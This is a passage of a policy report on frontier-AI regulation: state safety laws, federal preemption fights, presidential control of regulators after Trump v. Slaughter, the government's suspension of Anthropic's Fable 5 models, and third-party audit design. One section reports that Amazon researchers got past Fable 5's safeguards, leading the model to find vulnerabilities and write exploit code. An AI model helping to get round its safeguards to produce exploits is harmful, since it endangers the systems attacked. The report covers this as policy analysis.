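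Illinois came next with SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. TechNet, a trade group, objected to the audits because no national auditing standards existed. NetChoice and two other trade groups opposed the bill on similar grounds, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

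OpenAI's support surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that had fought the company over earlier bills. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to drop the audits. Lehane explained the support by saying that fairly strong safety rules could help reverse the public's growing opposition to AI. The audit requirement is also modest, because the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own published plan.

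Legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer cannot easily ignore them. As with chemicals, the strictest large state can influence what companies do elsewhere. OpenAI's common standard holds only if every important state stops at the same point, so anyone who wants stricter rules needs only one state to go further, as Illinois did.

Anthropic appears to be using this asymmetry. Terms.Law (2026), a legal commentary site, describes a "ratchet" in which the company has backed a stronger bill in each new state. In Massachusetts it supported a requirement for outside evaluators of catastrophic risk. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane instead warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A federal law barring stricter state rules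 would protect OpenAI's standard from these bills, but Congress would have to pass it.

### Congress refuses to override the states

The industry's allies had already tried twice to get Congress to block state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Under a special procedure for budget bills, the Senate could pass the package with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but on 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

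That November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans would try to add a ban to the annual defence bill, and President Trump urged them to, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Congress considers the defence bill essential, so a legislator who would reject preemption on its own might accept it as part of that bill. The attempt failed too. By March 2026, Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to a package of child-safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

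Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout, so their defeat supports Tsebelis's decision not to count a governing party in Washington as a single veto player.

### Pressure without a statute

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also called for a national framework that would override state laws, except those on child safety.

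An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. OpenAI had acknowledged this in a footnote to its own proposals to the White House, writing that preemption would "require an act of Congress", as National Law Review noted. The task force can only ask a judge to find that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission tried to supply such a conflict by proposing a policy statement that existing federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

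Federal pressure can still weaken a state law without a court victory. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued to overturn it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

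Replacing the 2024 law required new legislation, which the law's defenders could try to block at each veto point. But a lawsuit gives defenders less reason to block a replacement, because it makes the existing law less certain to survive. The suits may not fully explain why the law was replaced, since Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it.

The White House stopped an AI bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs dismissed it in a single sentence as "unfixable" (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). White House officials had also urged Fiefia to drop the bill, and one told him that no change would satisfy them, according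 to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The White House opposed Utah's AI regulation bill but had no vote in the state's legislature. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, used a veto point inside it when he moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and it never got a final vote (Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)). Florida's House speaker likewise refused to schedule an AI bill that the state Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported. The speaker said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

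The Utah episode would count as capture only if developers had sought the intervention, and neither Axios nor Utah Public Radio reported that any did. The administration had reasons of its own, including competition with China. More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump to object. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

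On 7 May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a wide-ranging AI bill. Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The cases side by side

| Measure | Veto point and who used it | What the firms wanted | Who prevailed |
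|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Governor vetoed it | OpenAI and Meta opposed it | Opponents |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Legislators softened it, then the governor signed | Anthropic endorsed it; industry lobbyists sought changes | Both sides in part |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Governor traded her signature for a rewrite | OpenAI wanted California's text | Mostly OpenAI |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | House majority leader set it aside after the White House memo | No reported position | White House |
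| Colorado rewrite, 2026 | None; the state replaced its law during lawsuits | xAI sued to overturn the old law | Opponents of the old law |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Governor declined to veto it | CCIA asked for a veto | Supporters |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | None used | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; trade groups against | Supporters |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Technology lobby wanted preemption | Defenders of state laws |
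| Preemption in the defence bill, 2025 | Congress left it out | Technology lobby wanted preemption | Defenders of state laws |

In these nine cases, veto points did not always help the industry. They stopped rules in California and Utah, but they also stopped preemption twice in Congress. In all four cases, the side that wanted to keep the existing policy won. The cases also suggest that the industry gained at least as much from bargaining under the threat of a veto as from vetoes themselves, since such bargaining made New York's law resemble California's.

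These nine cases cannot show how often either side wins, because they all attracted attention through the fights over them. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, so most bills fail, often with little publicity. A random sample of issues, like the one Baumgartner and colleagues used to study lobbying in Washington, would give a fairer picture.

The three laws are also closer to one long negotiation than to three separate tests, because New York copied California and Illinois built on both. Their outcomes are open to dispute too. Bores lost much of his original text but still counted the RAISE Act as a victory because it went further than SB 53 (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)).

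The record includes many veto points but no cases of divided government, which is a larger gap for anyone comparing forms of government. In every one of these states, a single party held the governorship and both chambers during the dispute, and Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026. Democratic governors rejected or weakened bills from Democratic legislatures, and Republican leaders shelved a Republican's bill.

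### The federal bill

The most serious attempt at a federal law began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

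Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that NetChoice objected to the compromise draft's audits and safety groups objected to its preemption. Two other industry groups supported the draft, but the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it even as a basis for discussion, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

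Bullock, who works on AI safety law, would accept federal audits and reporting duties in exchange for dropping the equivalent state ones. But he thought the courts would probably read the draft's wording more broadly than that, because no earlier statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating". The industry would get either a fair exchange or a general exemption, depending on how judges interpreted the phrase.

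The draft's expiry terms were more balanced. Its audit and safety plan requirements would lapse after three years, along with its preemption of state laws, unless Congress renewed them. Developers therefore could not escape the federal duties by blocking renewal and keep their protection from state laws. Fiefia still objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Science Committee cleared its bills in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

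Splitting the package let its easier parts, research funding and teacher training, move ahead without the safety rules. Those rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and waited in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The act also included a version of preemption. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. This is narrower than the June wording, but it covers the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

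On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption instead. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

For a developer, the two kinds of preemption are almost opposites. The July version would have prevented state rules from becoming stricter than federal law. A federal floor would raise the weakest states to the federal level and let the others keep tightening their rules. It would also raise the new legal question of which law is more protective. If a state demanded reports within 48 hours but set lower fines than the federal law, a developer and the state's attorney general could each argue that the comparison favoured them.

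### Divided government from January 2027

Trahan had a good reason to change her terms in November. Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, while Trump remains president. Before the election, House Republicans would support a safety bill only if it included preemption. From January, Democrats can pass one in the House without Republican votes. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) suggested that they may therefore prefer to wait instead of accepting the concessions they made in 2026.

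They cannot enact it by themselves. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans must join them. If Trump vetoes the bill and every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require the support of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

A broad moratorium on state laws is even less likely to pass than it was in 2025, because its opponents control both chambers of Congress. The most likely federal outcome is therefore no major change in either direction, unless both sides compromise. A bargain like Obernolte and Trahan's is still possible, since Trump wants a single national standard and many Democrats want mandatory audits. The parties would have to agree on whether states could set stricter rules than that standard, which the two sponsors had been unable to settle.

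Under divided government, Democrats will chair the committees. Even without a new law, they will decide which bills get a hearing and can investigate AI companies and their dealings with the administration. They may also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president needs, as Republicans tried to do with preemption.

Veto points inside the Democratic majority will matter too. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take part of their jurisdiction. If they succeed, a broad bill will again have to pass through several committees. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia and the heads of EPIC and CCIA disagreed about preemption, but none of them expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

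When Washington deadlocks, developers are now still bound by the state laws, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape, and other states can now pass stricter ones. In 2024, deadlock left developers without rules. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. This gives safety advocates more states where they can seek new duties for developers, but OpenAI can try to persuade those states' governors, an approach that worked for it in California and New York even though Democrats controlled both.

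## Can an AI regulator be independent of the president or government?

Congress has not created a federal regulator for frontier AI. If it does, it probably cannot protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal by the president, a protection it gave the leaders of many earlier agencies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. Earlier that month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. It did so without using an independent agency, a new statute or a published rule.

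### The end of protection from dismissal

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress gave it five commissioners with staggered terms, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that 1935 case, the Supreme Court let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being dismissed without cause because it considered their work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive.

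Six of the nine justices voted to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss at will the officers who exercise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said that an agency exercises this power when it executes a mandate from Congress against private parties. Writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court all count. An AI regulator that set safety tests and penalised developers would almost certainly be exercising executive power.

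Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887. She predicted chaos as lower courts tried to work out which other officials had lost protection from removal, and warned that policy would depend more on "presidential whim".

On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, it voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of possibly making false statements on mortgage agreements, but had not given her a proper chance to respond. The majority also held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal, because the national banks of the early republic had operated independently of the president.

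The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy deserved this exception. An AI regulator has no comparable history. A body that only tested models and gave advice could argue that it has no power over private parties, but the Court has not said whether Congress could protect its leaders from removal by the president.

### Who decides what a statute means

The Court had already weakened agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For the previous 40 years, judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

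Suppose an AI law covers models that pose "severe" risks, and the agency applies it to a model that helps hackers. If the developer sues, the agency has to convince the court that its reading of the law is the best one, whereas a reasonable reading used to be enough. A safety group could challenge a lenient reading on the same grounds if it could prove that the reading harmed its members. None of the challengers in the recent asbestos case proved such harm. Congress can reduce the problem by expressly telling the agency to define "severe", which *Loper Bright* still allows.

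### Going over the regulator's head

After *Slaughter*, a developer that cannot persuade an AI commission can ask the president to put pressure on its members. Suppose the developer wants the commission to drop a safety test, and winning over a majority of the commissioners would take 60 units of money or effort. With protected commissioners, it would have to spend the 60. If the president can dismiss them, the cost depends on who the president is:

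| President's attitude | Cheapest route for the developer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and costs 20 to persuade | Ask the president to press the commissioners | 20 |
| Pays no attention to AI | Persuade the commissioners | 60 |
| Wants strict tests, and costs 150 to persuade | Change the president's mind | 150 |

In the last case, persuading the commissioners would not help the developer, because the president would replace them. Presidential control therefore makes capture easier under some presidents and harder under others, while protecting commissioners from removal keeps the cost of capture closer to 60 under all of them. A developer can also wait for a sympathetic president, although a strict one might take office first.

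Large companies have much better access to the president than small ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Unlike a private call, public comments to a commission at least leave a record that rivals and safety groups can answer.

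Supporters of presidential control reply that commissioners don't answer to anyone voters can remove. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations (OIRA), welcomes this part of the ruling in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*. In 2025 Trump had ordered independent commissions to submit their important rules to OIRA with a cost-benefit assessment. Dudley thinks *Slaughter* supports that order, and that independent agencies' analysis has tended to be weaker because they escaped review. An outside reviewer might notice that an agency had accepted an industry's figures too readily. But chemical companies already seek meetings with OIRA, so review also gives firms more officials to persuade.

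A president who can dismiss commissioners can also break up a close relationship between an agency and an industry. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, firmly opposed President Roosevelt's antitrust programme, and Roosevelt dismissed him to put its supporters on the FTC. The same power would have sped up reform of the Civil Aeronautics Board, but presidents achieved that reform through ordinary appointments.

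### How much did the ruling change?

Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology policy at Georgetown University, expects only a small increase in presidential power. In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (2026), he points out that presidents could already choose which commissioner chaired an agency, and that the chair sets its priorities. The Federal Communications Commission imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers under a chair appointed by President Obama and repealed them under one appointed by President Trump. The Food and Drug Administration, whose commissioner the president could always fire, left scientific decisions to its experts by custom.

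Zachary Price, a law professor, makes a similar argument in Notice & Comment's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*. He cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis that found little correlation between agencies' legal protection from dismissal and their reputation for independence. The Federal Reserve has both, but Price attributes much of its independence to political support. When a prosecutor appointed by Trump investigated the Fed's spending on a building, a Republican senator held up all nominations to the Fed until the government dropped the case.

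These arguments are convincing about an agency's general direction, but less so about individual decisions. Before *Slaughter*, a president could demote a chair who refused to help a favoured company, but the chair could stay on as a commissioner and, like commissioners from the other party, vote against the company and publish a dissent. Dissenters seldom had the votes to stop a lenient decision, but they could read the confidential file and tell the public if something was wrong. MacCarthy accepts that the ruling weakens this diversity of views and lets a president remove anyone about to vote against the president's wishes.

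Congress will also find it hard to take back the powers it gave to commissions it thought were independent, because the veto points that made those agencies hard to create now protect the president's control over them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a president would probably veto a bill to take the powers back, so Congress might need two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

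### The FTC's statement on state AI laws

The FTC's proposed policy statement on preemption of state AI laws, released within days of the ruling, is an early test of this dispute. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. J. B. Branch, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, sees it as a sign that a formerly independent commission is adopting the president's priorities. Branch notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the FTC concedes in its statement that the Act contains no express preemption. The FTC had usually treated federal consumer law as a minimum that states could exceed, and one of its rules expressly leaves equally or more protective state laws in place.

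The timing does not show that *Slaughter* caused the change. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, more than six months before the ruling, Trump had already told the FTC to write a statement on preemption. That supports MacCarthy's view that presidents could already direct the commission's policy. But Trump had dismissed the two commissioners before issuing the order, and the Supreme Court had let Slaughter's removal stand while it considered her case, so the commission had lost much of its practical independence by the time it wrote the statement.

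The statement does not prove capture either. Technology companies wanted preemption, and Congress had refused it twice, but a president who wanted a single national policy for his own reasons could have ordered the same text. Evidence that companies proposed or drafted the text would make the case for capture much stronger.

The statement also shows how *Loper Bright* can limit capture. Judges do not have to accept the FTC's reading of Section 5, and Branch cites an earlier Supreme Court decision that agencies have no special authority to declare state law preempted. The White House can therefore control the commission's position much more easily than it can make that position law.

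### Regulation by private letter

A president can also avoid commissions. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes how presidents can govern the economy by imposing rules directly, using powers from Congress or the Constitution. Courts review these rules less strictly than agency rules, especially when the rules concern national security. Unlike agencies, the president does not have to publish proposed rules for comment. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to grow, partly because polarization has deadlocked Congress and courts now strike down ambitious agency rules more readily.

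Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026:

- On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.
- On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.
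- On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
- Later in June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch.
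- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

The government did not publish the letter to Anthropic or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Lawfare reported that officials had often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is doubtful that giving someone access to a model counts as an export at all, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review.

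A court might have answered that question if Anthropic had sued. But Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A lawsuit could also have kept the models offline for longer than negotiations did. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

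### What the companies negotiated

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit.

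Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the capability was not new. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders check its side of the dispute.

Anthropic trained an additional filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if it failed to do so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised staff to work alongside government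 evaluators, and computing power for their tests. This should improve the tests, but the evaluators could come to depend on the developer's staff and equipment, as the FAA came to depend on Boeing.

OpenAI described its own restriction as voluntary. Yet Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). He later said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but, according to Fortune (2026), did not say what they were. When the government lifted the limits, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had not needed permission.

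Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June order. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this threat makes the "voluntary" process equivalent to licensing.

A captured government would not usually behave this way. Officials took a leading company's main product off the market, and executives who had supported Trump's promises of deregulation complained that the crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). But a company could use the same process against a rival or to get lenient terms for itself. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Fable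 5's safeguards with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision was not based on a phone call.

Amazon sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had conflicting interests, and its researchers may simply have been worried. Its motives are hard to determine without a public record. Commerce lifted its controls without publishing the kind of reasons *State Farm* requires when an agency relaxes a rule, so the public could not tell whether the decision reflected a sound safety agreement or a favour.

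The process that followed is also secret. The White House finalised its framework for reviewing new models by early August but had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that developers do not have to disclose the results of a review or say whether they took part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This gives established firms a head start in preparing for review. It would count as entry-barrier capture only if they had sought the secrecy or the exclusion, and there is no public evidence that they did.

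### Protections that remain lawful

*Slaughter* concerned dismissal, and Congress can still shape an agency in other ways.

**Funding.** In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. A similar arrangement would stop a developer's allies in Congress from threatening an AI agency's budget each year. It would offer less protection from the president, whose appointee could decline to request or spend the money. The bureau's acting head declined to request money in February 2025, telling the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more for the time being.

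Congress has long required some officials to have relevant experience. Since 2006, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency has needed a background in emergency management. A statute could similarly require AI commissioners to have technical expertise and no recent financial ties to a developer. Such conditions are probably still lawful if they leave the president a real choice of candidates. The Senate can also reject a nominee. But these checks apply only at appointment, so they would not stop the president from later dismissing a well-qualified commissioner.

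**Civil-service staff.** The Court did not decide whether the president can dismiss officials below an agency's leadership at will. Price argues that Congress should still be able to protect them, because their superiors can overrule their decisions. If a scientist reports that a model failed a safety test, a political appointee who disagrees has to overrule the finding openly, which is politically damaging. Price also thinks job protection matters more to career staff than to commissioners, who can expect to find other work easily. The Court may not accept his argument, because parts of the *Slaughter* opinion describe subordinate officers as exercising the president's power.

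According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedure. Congress could require any official who restricts an AI model, or lifts a restriction, to publish the evidence and legal authority within a fixed number of days, except for details that would help an attacker. It could also extend judicial review to export controls on models. Conner suggests letting Congress override such decisions, but under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

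**Voting rules.** Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require support from at least one of the other two. The president could dismiss both, but then the commission could not act. Developers would want the president to fill the seats if they needed the commission's approval to release a model, but they would benefit from the vacancies if they could release models until the commission wrote a rule.

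### The EU and the UK

Neither the EU nor the UK has given its main frontier AI body the formal independence that Congress once gave the FTC. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal identity. The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the office does most of that work. The Act allowed the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

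The commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, which protects the AI Office from a country that wants to favour its own developer. The office has less protection from the Commission's own political priorities, which include helping Europe's AI industry to grow. EU law requires privacy regulators, by contrast, to be independent of government. A developer that dislikes the AI Office's position can appeal to the commissioners above it, much as an American company can appeal to the White House. It would have to persuade more than one person, because the commissioners decide collectively.

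The Commission also interprets the rules it enforces. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident is poorly suited to AI models. It covers serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects, so a developer might not have to report a cyberattack that damaged only data. The Commission recognised this in its guidelines and tried to work around it for cybersecurity. A future Commission could narrow the guidelines without amending the Act, although the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act means.

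The UK's AI Security Institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in 2023 without statutory powers, and it has relied on developers' cooperation for access to their models. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls it far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, but its power comes from its staff and expertise. Ministers can change its priorities without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

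A developer has less to gain from capturing an institute that cannot block a release, though it might still want a favourable report or an easier test. The developer can also respond to unwelcome findings by withholding its next model from the institute, a threat that would not work against a regulator with a legal right of access.

Europe's access to American models also depends on Washington. In early June 2026 Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the export controls cut it off days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even if the AI Office were fully independent of European politicians, a letter from the US Commerce Department could stop it from examining a model.

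## Which safeguards against capture have been shown to work?

Independence from the president does not free a regulator from the influence of the firms it oversees. Researchers have measured how well a few other safeguards reduce that influence, though mostly outside the AI industry. The strongest evidence comes from factories in India.

### Auditors the factory cannot choose

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. To limit the conflict of interest, an audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports.

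Officials, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were still unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement with the board's help. A random draw placed 233 factories under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while 240 others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

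- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

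Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, while only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

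The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from a better choice of auditors. Auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, so the improvement was incomplete.

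Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern matches the penalties imposed by the board, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it. Honest audits changed behaviour because the board was willing to punish the worst offenders, and a captured board might have ignored the audits.

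The size of the effect on pollution is uncertain because it depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings under the old system. Capping such readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. In both groups, roughly three in ten factories also filed no audit in a given year, so auditors could not expose violations there.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked them, and back-checks would be less effective if factories could keep hiring auditors known for leniency.

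The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state, and factories have paid a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave the fees to later guidelines. Other clauses in the rules refer to audits that a company assigns, and a broad reading of those clauses by officials could bring back the old conflict of interest.

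Evidence from outside India supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

The method would need some changes for frontier AI. A second team can measure the same chimney within days, but repeating a test of an AI model may require the developer's computers and confidential data. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and for such complex work Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. If only three firms were qualified to audit frontier models, a developer could easily guess which might audit it next. But a firm would no longer win work by being lenient, and back-checks could still catch lenient audits, much as rotation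 exposed lenient bank supervisors in the United States.

### Do future jobs make officials lenient?

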